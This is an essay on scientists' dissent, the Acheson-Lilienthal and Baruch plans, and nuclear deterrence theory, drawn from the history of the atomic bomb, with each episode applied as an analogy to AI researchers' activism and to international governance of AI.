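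James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save, but the committee had discussed this and concluded that the loss of trust might outweigh the lives saved. Historians are unsure whether Stimson ever read the report. On 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had recommended using it without warning.

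Szilard next tried a petition. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed in its final version of 17 July by Szilard and 69 colleagues, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Groves insisted that it go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. By the time it reached Stimson's office, Stimson was in Europe with Truman. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

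Groves was meanwhile looking for a way to punish Szilard, who had written the petition. On 4 July he had written to Cherwell to ask about Cherwell's meeting with Szilard (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). Two later lists in the project's files sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when they left their jobs, which suggests that officials meant to retaliate.

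Compton also had the laboratory polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Preferred procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
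| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The top three rows add up to 87%, and *Unexpected Opposition*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, reports that somebody used that total to show support for bombing. But 85% did not choose the most effective military use. How much support the poll shows depends largely on what the largest group meant by a "military demonstration in Japan". The ballot did not define the phrase, which could mean a strike on an isolated base or on a small city.

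### Scientists with access

Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer made up the Scientific Panel, which advised the Interim Committee directly. On 16 June they wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

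The same two-page paper recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell Russia, France and China about it and ask how they could cooperate to improve international relations. Bohr had wanted much of this. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The government followed the panel's advice where it supported a decision already made and largely ignored the rest. The four men were heard because they had access, but it is hard to find anything they changed.

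The panel added that scientists had no "special competence" in the political and military problems of atomic power. Oppenheimer, who had already signed the panel's advice to bomb Japan, seems to have used much the same argument to stop Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, who had meant to circulate it there, recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business exerting political pressure of that kind.

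### The fight for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and they soon opposed a bill that Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945. War Department lawyers had written the draft. The bill would have created a part-time commission with a powerful administrator, who could be a serving military officer, and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. May scheduled one day of hearings and called mostly supporters, including Groves and Bush.

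The protests against the bill came from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and the best-known scientists did not lead them. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer all found the bill acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. Szilard and others went to Washington, lobbied members of Congress and helped form what became the Federation of American Scientists. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, among the scientists' allies. May conceded a second day of hearings. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

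In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill, with the physicist Edward Condon advising his committee. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. It gave a full-time civilian commission control of the laboratories, factories and bombs, over Groves's objections.

This was a victory, though Congress partly reversed it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while members were working on the bill, and they tightened its secrecy provisions, adding the born-secret rule. They also added a committee through which the armed forces could advise the commission. The scientists' larger aim was international control, which governments took up separately in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and failed to achieve.

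FAS's *Our History* calls the federation "instrumental" in passing the act. This is the federation's view of itself, but it is plausible. In 1946 the scientists were asking for civilian control of the military, which many Americans already believed in, and elected politicians had yet to decide. In June 1945, by contrast, the scientists had been trying to reverse a secret decision that a few officials had already made.

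### The hydrogen bomb

The new law also gave scientists a permanent advisory role in the government through the General Advisory Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer. After the Soviet test of 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". One such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to a commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

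The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Glenn Seaborg absent, and all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wanted an unqualified commitment never to develop the weapon. Using it, they wrote, "would involve a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians" (General Advisory Committee 1949, quoted in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

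Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, as did McMahon, whose law had created the committee. Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue on 31 January 1950. The debate had been mostly secret, so the scientists could not call on the civic groups and newspapers that had helped them four years earlier. The Soviet test had also made it much harder to win support for restraint.

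The physicist Herbert York later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. He had been the first director of Livermore, the laboratory founded to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, so he had no obvious reason to favour the bomb's opponents. He argued that the United States could have waited safely because it was developing very large fission bombs, one of which yielded about 500 kilotons in a test in November 1952. The benefit of waiting is less clear. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

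### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief congressional aide on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Nichols, now the commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a list of 24 charges. Almost all concerned his communist friends, relatives and associates, most of them long known to the government, and his changing accounts of a wartime approach on behalf of the Soviets. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

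Oppenheimer could have resigned as a consultant, but he asked for a hearing, which ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954. It was nominally an inquiry but worked like a trial without the protections. The three board members spent a week beforehand reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and could not see many of the documents Robb used. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phones and passed on what it learned about his legal strategy.

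Robb's questions on the hydrogen bomb show what an adviser risked by putting an opinion in writing. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Robb read him the sentence in the 1949 annex saying that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme. Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary. "If you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him," he told the board, in testimony reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

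The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld the result 4–1 on 29 June, a day before his contract would have expired. Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report, dissented. The majority cited Oppenheimer's character and associations and said that his advice on the hydrogen bomb had played no part, but few of his colleagues believed this.

On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have had a clearance.

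The Oppenheimer hearing frightened people, but it did not end scientific advice to the government. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser and moved a committee of scientists into the White House. Rabi sat on it, despite having testified for Oppenheimer. President Nixon abolished the arrangement in 1973, after some members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

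### Pugwash

Scientists outside government set up their own talks between East and West. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto asking scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Bohr decided not to sign because, according to Aaserud, he believed that any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information between nations. In 1957, 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash at the invitation of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The main organiser was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

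Pugwash participants came as individuals, met in private and did not quote one another afterwards, so they could try out an idea without committing a government to it and then report it to officials at home. The Soviet participants were less independent, because the Communist Party approved who went and expected reports. They could speak less freely, but the Party's involvement made them more useful as messengers.

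Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a political science study based partly on Soviet archives and interviews. Missile defence is one of his main examples. Through the 1960s, American scientists told Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and in a smaller study group, that defences would push each side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd. Premier Alexei Kosygin was still telling President Johnson in 1967 that defence was moral, but in 1972 Moscow signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Evangelista also credits scientists with helping to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to halt nuclear tests in 1985 and admit American seismologists the next year. He attributes the scientists' uneven record to the Soviet system, in which outsiders could rarely reach top leaders but a leader they convinced could change policy quickly.

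In *Strange Stability* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that arms-control scientists had less influence than they and their admirers believed. Many also worked as consultants to the Pentagon and its contractors. Their central idea, that a stable balance of forces prevents war, could justify new weapons as easily as limits on them.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem, since Wilson writes mainly about American advisers and Evangelista's best evidence is Soviet. Cost also mattered in missile defence. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and the Americans had begun to build a rival one. The scientists probably gave Soviet leaders a respectable reason to do what was becoming attractive anyway. Gorbachev's test moratorium is better evidence for Evangelista, because the Soviet military disliked it and the United States kept testing.

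### Dissent among AI researchers

Most AI researchers work for companies and have no security clearance to lose, so unlike the Chicago scientists they can resign, publish their objections and be working for a competitor within weeks. Their main risk is financial. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, and several journalists made it public.

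AI scientists' freedom to speak has not given them much control over the technology. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people added their names, but no leading company stopped. In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and, in the *New York Times*, attacked its plans for advertising, but the company went ahead with the advertisements.

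Narrower demands have done better. In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In September 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers. The letter was one influence among several, but the passage of this law is AI's closest parallel to the fight of 1945 and 1946, with a specific bill, public hearings and undecided legislators. In March 2026 OpenAI added a limit on domestic surveillance to a new contract with the Pentagon, after criticism from employees, customers and outsiders. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, still resigned over the deal.

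Scientists have also tried to copy Pugwash. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. At their meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others called for international red lines that governments could verify. Neither the US nor China has adopted any. In July 2026 a Nobel laureates' assembly met in Italy to discuss AI and nuclear war. Daryl Kimball warned there, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), that AI in nuclear command systems could weaken human control over decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By then, unofficial groups of American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for several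 years, so they may deserve some credit, though both governments gave up little by agreeing.

These dialogues are new, and Pugwash took years to produce visible results. They also face a difficulty that Pugwash did not, since a Chinese or American researcher who convinces an official still has to reckon with companies that have their own plans and investors. Soviet physicists did not have this problem, because the Kremlin controlled the only Soviet organisation that could build a bomb.

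Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest a more technical role, in which AI researchers work with arms-control specialists on tests for dangerous AI systems. Nuclear inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring its neutrons, but nobody has a comparable test for AI. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good nuclear precedent for this work. Its seismologists spent years designing a network to monitor a nuclear test ban before governments agreed to one. AI researchers could start now, without first persuading a president or a chief executive to stop anything.

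## The plans to put atomic energy under international ownership

The United States, Britain and Canada declared in November 1945 that they wanted international control of atomic energy, and two months later the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how. The United States had no detailed plan to offer, so James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to write one. The committee, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves, handed most of the work to five consultants. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. David Lilienthal, the chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, and the other three were executives at a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric.

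The consultants worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. They had expected to list options without recommending any, but they agreed on a plan. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants unanimously gave up the obvious idea they had started with, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. An enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor works in much the same way whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. If countries own such plants and only promise not to make weapons, an inspector has to work out what the operators intend.

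That would take an enormous number of inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single enrichment plant of the kind at Oak Ridge. The inspectors would have to watch people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Good engineers would not want such a job, which the consultants compared to serving in a Prohibition squad. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

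The consultants thought rivalry between countries was an even bigger problem. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, and no number of inspectors could remove that suspicion while each country owned its own plants.

### An authority that owns the mines

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own every dangerous part of the atomic energy industry. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. The plan relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that thorium, the other possible source of bomb material, is useless without some uranium to start with.

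Under this arrangement, inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. If only the authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is illegal, whatever the owner plans to do with the ore. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light" that other countries could act on without waiting for evidence of misuse.

Countries and companies could keep anything of little use in making a bomb, such as radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors. They could even run power reactors on fuel leased from the authority, which would first "denature" it by mixing in another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a weapon. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. About half of all nuclear power would remain under international control, because each kilowatt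 from a safe reactor required roughly one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel.

The authority would also do research, including research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would recognise new dangers. The research would help it recruit good people. An engineer who came to advise on a reactor would also learn more about what was going on there than a policeman would.

The consultants did not think the authority could defend its plants against the host country, since a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. A government could still seize those on its territory and rearm, but the others would know at once and would start from a roughly equal position, because they would have similar plants within their own borders.

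Two of the technical assumptions proved unsound. Groves and others attacked denaturing within weeks. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a U.S. Department of State press release of 9 April, announced that Groves had gathered leading Manhattan Project scientists to review how much safety denaturing provided. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that never worked out, and the consultants had admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse it. Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that owning every mine had also become unworkable by the 1950s because uranium ore was so common.

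### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote parts of the plan. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan on 19 June.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
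|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns or leases them and runs them | Private industry does the mining, under licence or inspection | Countries keep them |
| Enrichment and plutonium plants | The authority owns them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a late stage, with no date set | The United States gives them up once the controls are working | Every country destroys its bombs within three months |
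| Punishment | Other countries act on the warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | The veto applies |

Bush had already proposed disarmament by stages in November 1945, and the consultants had deliberately left the timing to negotiators. Baruch wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, at a stage when the United States would not have to reveal anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then stop, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time. He said that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the United States was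 asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

The argument over the Security Council veto got more attention than it deserved. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council decided. Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. The veto probably mattered more to Moscow, because the United States and its allies had a majority on the Council and, without the veto, could have used it to justify a punishment legally.

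Gromyko wanted to ban the bomb first and then set up committees to exchange information and supervise the ban. The United States would have had to destroy its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Historians think Moscow expected a refusal and made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

At the end of December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was still a defeat, because a control system without the Soviet Union was pointless. The talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to the LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

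### Why the plans failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than one sufficient cause. The best candidate is Stalin's bomb programme. He was fully committed to it after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either, so the Soviet decision depended partly on what the United States did.

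The Americans were just as reluctant to disarm first. They had sent most of their soldiers home and counted on the bomb to make up for the larger Soviet army in Europe. But they had hardly any bombs. One military plan of January 1946 was based on having 196, when the real number was about seven. Secrecy was so tight that most American leaders did not know how small the stockpile was, and Truman was visibly shocked when he found out in 1947.

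Better drafting could not have solved the problem of inspection. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed to see most of Soviet industry. But American war planners were struggling to find targets in the Soviet Union because they lacked intelligence, and the inspectors' findings would have helped them. Soviet fears of this were reasonable. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed making Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviets to threaten their existence.

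Doubts about American sincerity were also justified, at least by the summer of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by then the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In July, while the commission was meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Oppenheimer, quoted by Summerscales, later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The consultants had meant their version seriously, but they had assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have the plants and be in a favourable position, which could hardly have reassured a Soviet reader.

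A more generous American offer would have tested Stalin's intentions and made it clearer who was to blame for the failure, but it probably would not have produced a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe think a treaty would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of roughly equal strength.

Their study also draws more hopeful lessons. A radical plan became official American policy within months, and some of its backers were hard-headed. Byrnes came to support cooperation after he found that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. But domestic politics repeatedly hindered the effort. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it, and the scientists who spent 1946 lobbying for civilian control at home had less time to examine the international plan.

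Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how people made decisions than from the outcome. By that standard, the confusion about the size of the stockpile is better evidence for AI policy than the final vote, because officials can misjudge their own country's position again, while nobody knows how often a plan like Baruch's would fail.

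### International ownership of AI

In a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz reports that they also argue rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. This is a useful test, although the 1946 plan would eventually have ended the American monopoly and was unfair mostly during the transition. A simple halt to all large AI training runs would do worse on this test, because American companies would keep their lead over Chinese ones for as long as the halt lasted.

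The mildest form of international ownership is a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments fund together. Nobody would have to give up a lead to create one, and there would be little to enforce. Companies would lose some staff to it and perhaps some chips. But it would also leave American and Chinese developers free to keep training their own models, so it would not stop a race. Its main value might be to give international inspectors colleagues who build advanced models themselves, which is the benefit the consultants saw in research.

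If governments wanted the joint laboratory to have the best model in the world, they would have to restrict its competitors. They would also need a new way to deal with seizure by the host country. Other members would notice immediately if the host took over a uranium plant, but copying a model's weights would leave the originals in place, so the theft could go unnoticed. Giving every member a copy would restore the balance between them, but it would also give thieves more places to steal from.

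Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) go further and revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. According to Hatz, they accept that countries would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that the idea has no modern precedent, but think that emerging technologies may need something on that scale. Applied strictly to AI, it would allow only an international body to carry out the largest training runs. The "red light" would then work much as it was supposed to for uranium. Any run above the limit by anyone else would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was for medicine or for weapons. The body would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to do more with less computing power, just as the consultants expected to keep redrawing their line between safe and dangerous work.

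Agreeing on the order of the steps would be as awkward as it was in 1946. Beijing would be in Stalin's position if China had to declare all its data centres before American companies handed over their models, and Washington would face a plan like Gromyko's if the companies had to go first. However, the United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946. Each would have something to disclose, so they could at least make some of the disclosures simultaneously.

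Enforcement would be harder for AI. The United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council, so deterring violations would depend on what other countries did on their own. Those countries would also have less time to act. The consultants expected a secret programme to take years to go from mining uranium to building a bomb, but a government that seized a large data centre could finish a very large training run within months.

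The biggest difference from 1946 is that private companies develop AI. The US government could have transferred Oak Ridge and Hanford to an international body, but AI developers belong to shareholders, so governments would have to buy or expropriate the most valuable part of the business. The companies could still sell products based on models licensed from the international body, much as private firms were to run reactors on leased fuel. The consultants never settled how to compensate the owners of uranium mines, and the owners of AI companies have much more to lose.

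An international body could instead own the chips and lease them out. Developers would keep their staff and models, and the leases could give inspectors a right of entry, as the consultants intended for reactor fuel. This would be easier on AI companies but would affect many other businesses that rely on the same chips. The body could begin with newly made chips and wait for the old ones to wear out, but today's owners would keep their lead for several years. China might accept this in return for advanced chips it cannot now buy. If it then broke the rules, the body could cut off its supply, though the chips already in China would keep working.

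Some people will want a technical shortcut, such as a chip that runs finished models but blocks its own use in large training runs. Such a chip would be the equivalent of denatured fuel, and engineers should try hard to defeat it before any government relies on it in a treaty.

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz also describes, would require less. The participating countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Companies would keep what they own, and the leading countries would not have to give up their lead. That makes the plan easier to start, but the RAND objection applies especially strongly to it, since the countries outside would see the leading countries writing the rules.

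*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The largest training runs meet the last two conditions, but governments disagree about the risks. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) objects that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is probably right about AI in hospitals or banks, but such rules would not settle who may train the most powerful models.

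The main obstacle at present is that governments want to win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race driven by the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this will not hand its best developers to an international body, however carefully the stages are designed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither China nor the United States has offered to put its own developers under international ownership.

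## Nuclear deterrence and its proposed AI version

After the plans for international ownership failed, the nuclear powers came to rely on deterrence, preventing attacks by convincing potential attackers that they would lose more than they could gain. American strategists developed much of the theory in the 1940s and 1950s, many of them at RAND, then funded by the Air Force. Since 2025, some writers on AI have argued that a related form of deterrence could stop a country from using AI to dominate others.

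### Weapons that survive an attack

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, set out the basic idea of nuclear deterrence in *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946. He reasoned that no defence would stop every atomic bomb and that a few could ruin a country. He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces had to change from winning wars to preventing them, and that the first step was to make sure a country could retaliate after an attack.

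Within about ten years many people assumed that any country with hydrogen bombs could do this. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads on missiles and the Americans had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, answered in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving so large an attack, even in a very strong shelter at its own separate base.

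Deterrence depended on the ability to strike back after an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. If each of the last five hurdles stops 20% of the remaining weapons, only about a third destroy their targets.

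American bombers did badly at the second hurdle, surviving an attack. A squadron cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would have to spend about ten times as much as the attacker. The average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation".

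Wohlstetter argued that if American forces were vulnerable enough, striking first could look like the smaller risk to the Soviets, even though he did not think they were eager for war. They might one day face a revolt in eastern Europe or fear an American attack. He also pointed out that they had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered.

### The fear of being second

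The economist Thomas Schelling studied that last possibility in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). He imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood this danger could still attack because each one's fear increased the other's.

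A simplified calculation shows what makes the trap more or less dangerous. Let F be the damage a country would suffer if it struck first and the other side hit back with whatever it had left. Let S be the damage if the other side struck first, and p the chance that it is about to. Waiting costs p × S on average, so striking first looks better when

p > F ÷ S

If retaliation would be 90% as bad as being hit first, a leader would have to be 90% sure that an attack was coming for striking first to make sense. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, so that retaliation would be only a tenth as bad as being hit first, the leader would have to be only 10% sure. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make both their owner and its enemy safer.

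This reasoning can reverse the usual preference for fewer weapons. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling supposed that a country needed to have 100 missiles left after an attack and that each enemy missile had an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country had 200 missiles, the enemy would need about 200 to leave it with 100. If it had 400, the enemy would need 800, and if it had 800, the enemy would need 2,400. An agreement limiting each side to 800 would therefore be more stable than one limiting each side to 200.

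### McNamara's standard and a worked example

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, quantified how much retaliation was enough. In the later version of his standard, American forces had to be able to respond to a surprise attack by killing between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. He called this "assured destruction". Donald Brennan, a critic, added "mutual" to produce the acronym MAD.

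McNamara used the percentages partly as a budgeting tool. According to figures he gave Congress in 1968, 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the industrial figure only to 77%, which gave him a reason to refuse the armed forces more missiles. He also had evidence against spending on defence. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes a study that the general led for most of a year, which found that the Soviets could overwhelm any system for limiting damage with a larger attack that cost less than the system.

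Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in underground silos and each attacking warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the attacker aims two at each silo, and the misses are independent, the chance that a silo survives is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The country would have about 40 missiles left. With one-megaton warheads, they would fall far short of McNamara's standard, but they could still destroy dozens of cities. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history. A leader who believed this would not launch the attack calmly, but might launch it if they expected to be attacked within the hour.

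Submarines make such a leader less likely to panic. By 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines, each with 16 missiles. If 20 were at sea where nobody could find them, 320 missiles would survive even if every silo were destroyed. The attacker would gain much less by going first, and the defender could wait to find out whether a warning was real. The submarines' weakness was communication, which Wohlstetter had already noted as his third hurdle. An enemy might jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that sent the orders.

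Putting many warheads on one missile has the opposite effect, because one missile can then destroy several others. Suppose both sides have 1,000 missiles in silos and nothing else.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 200 | 40 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 800 |

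An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each disarms itself, but with ten on each missile it destroys 960 of the victim's missiles and keeps 800 of its own. The victim's remaining 40 missiles would still carry 400 warheads, so the attack would still be reckless, but each side would know how much it could lose by waiting and would be tempted to launch on warning of an attack. A missile defence that could never stop 1,000 missiles might stop 40, which was one argument for the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited such defences. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wohlstetter conceded that a force able to blunt an enemy attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless the country also had a very strong ability to retaliate.

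### Accidents, false alarms and luck

Deterrence influences people who are deciding whether to attack, but it cannot prevent a bomb from going off by accident. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented an explosion.

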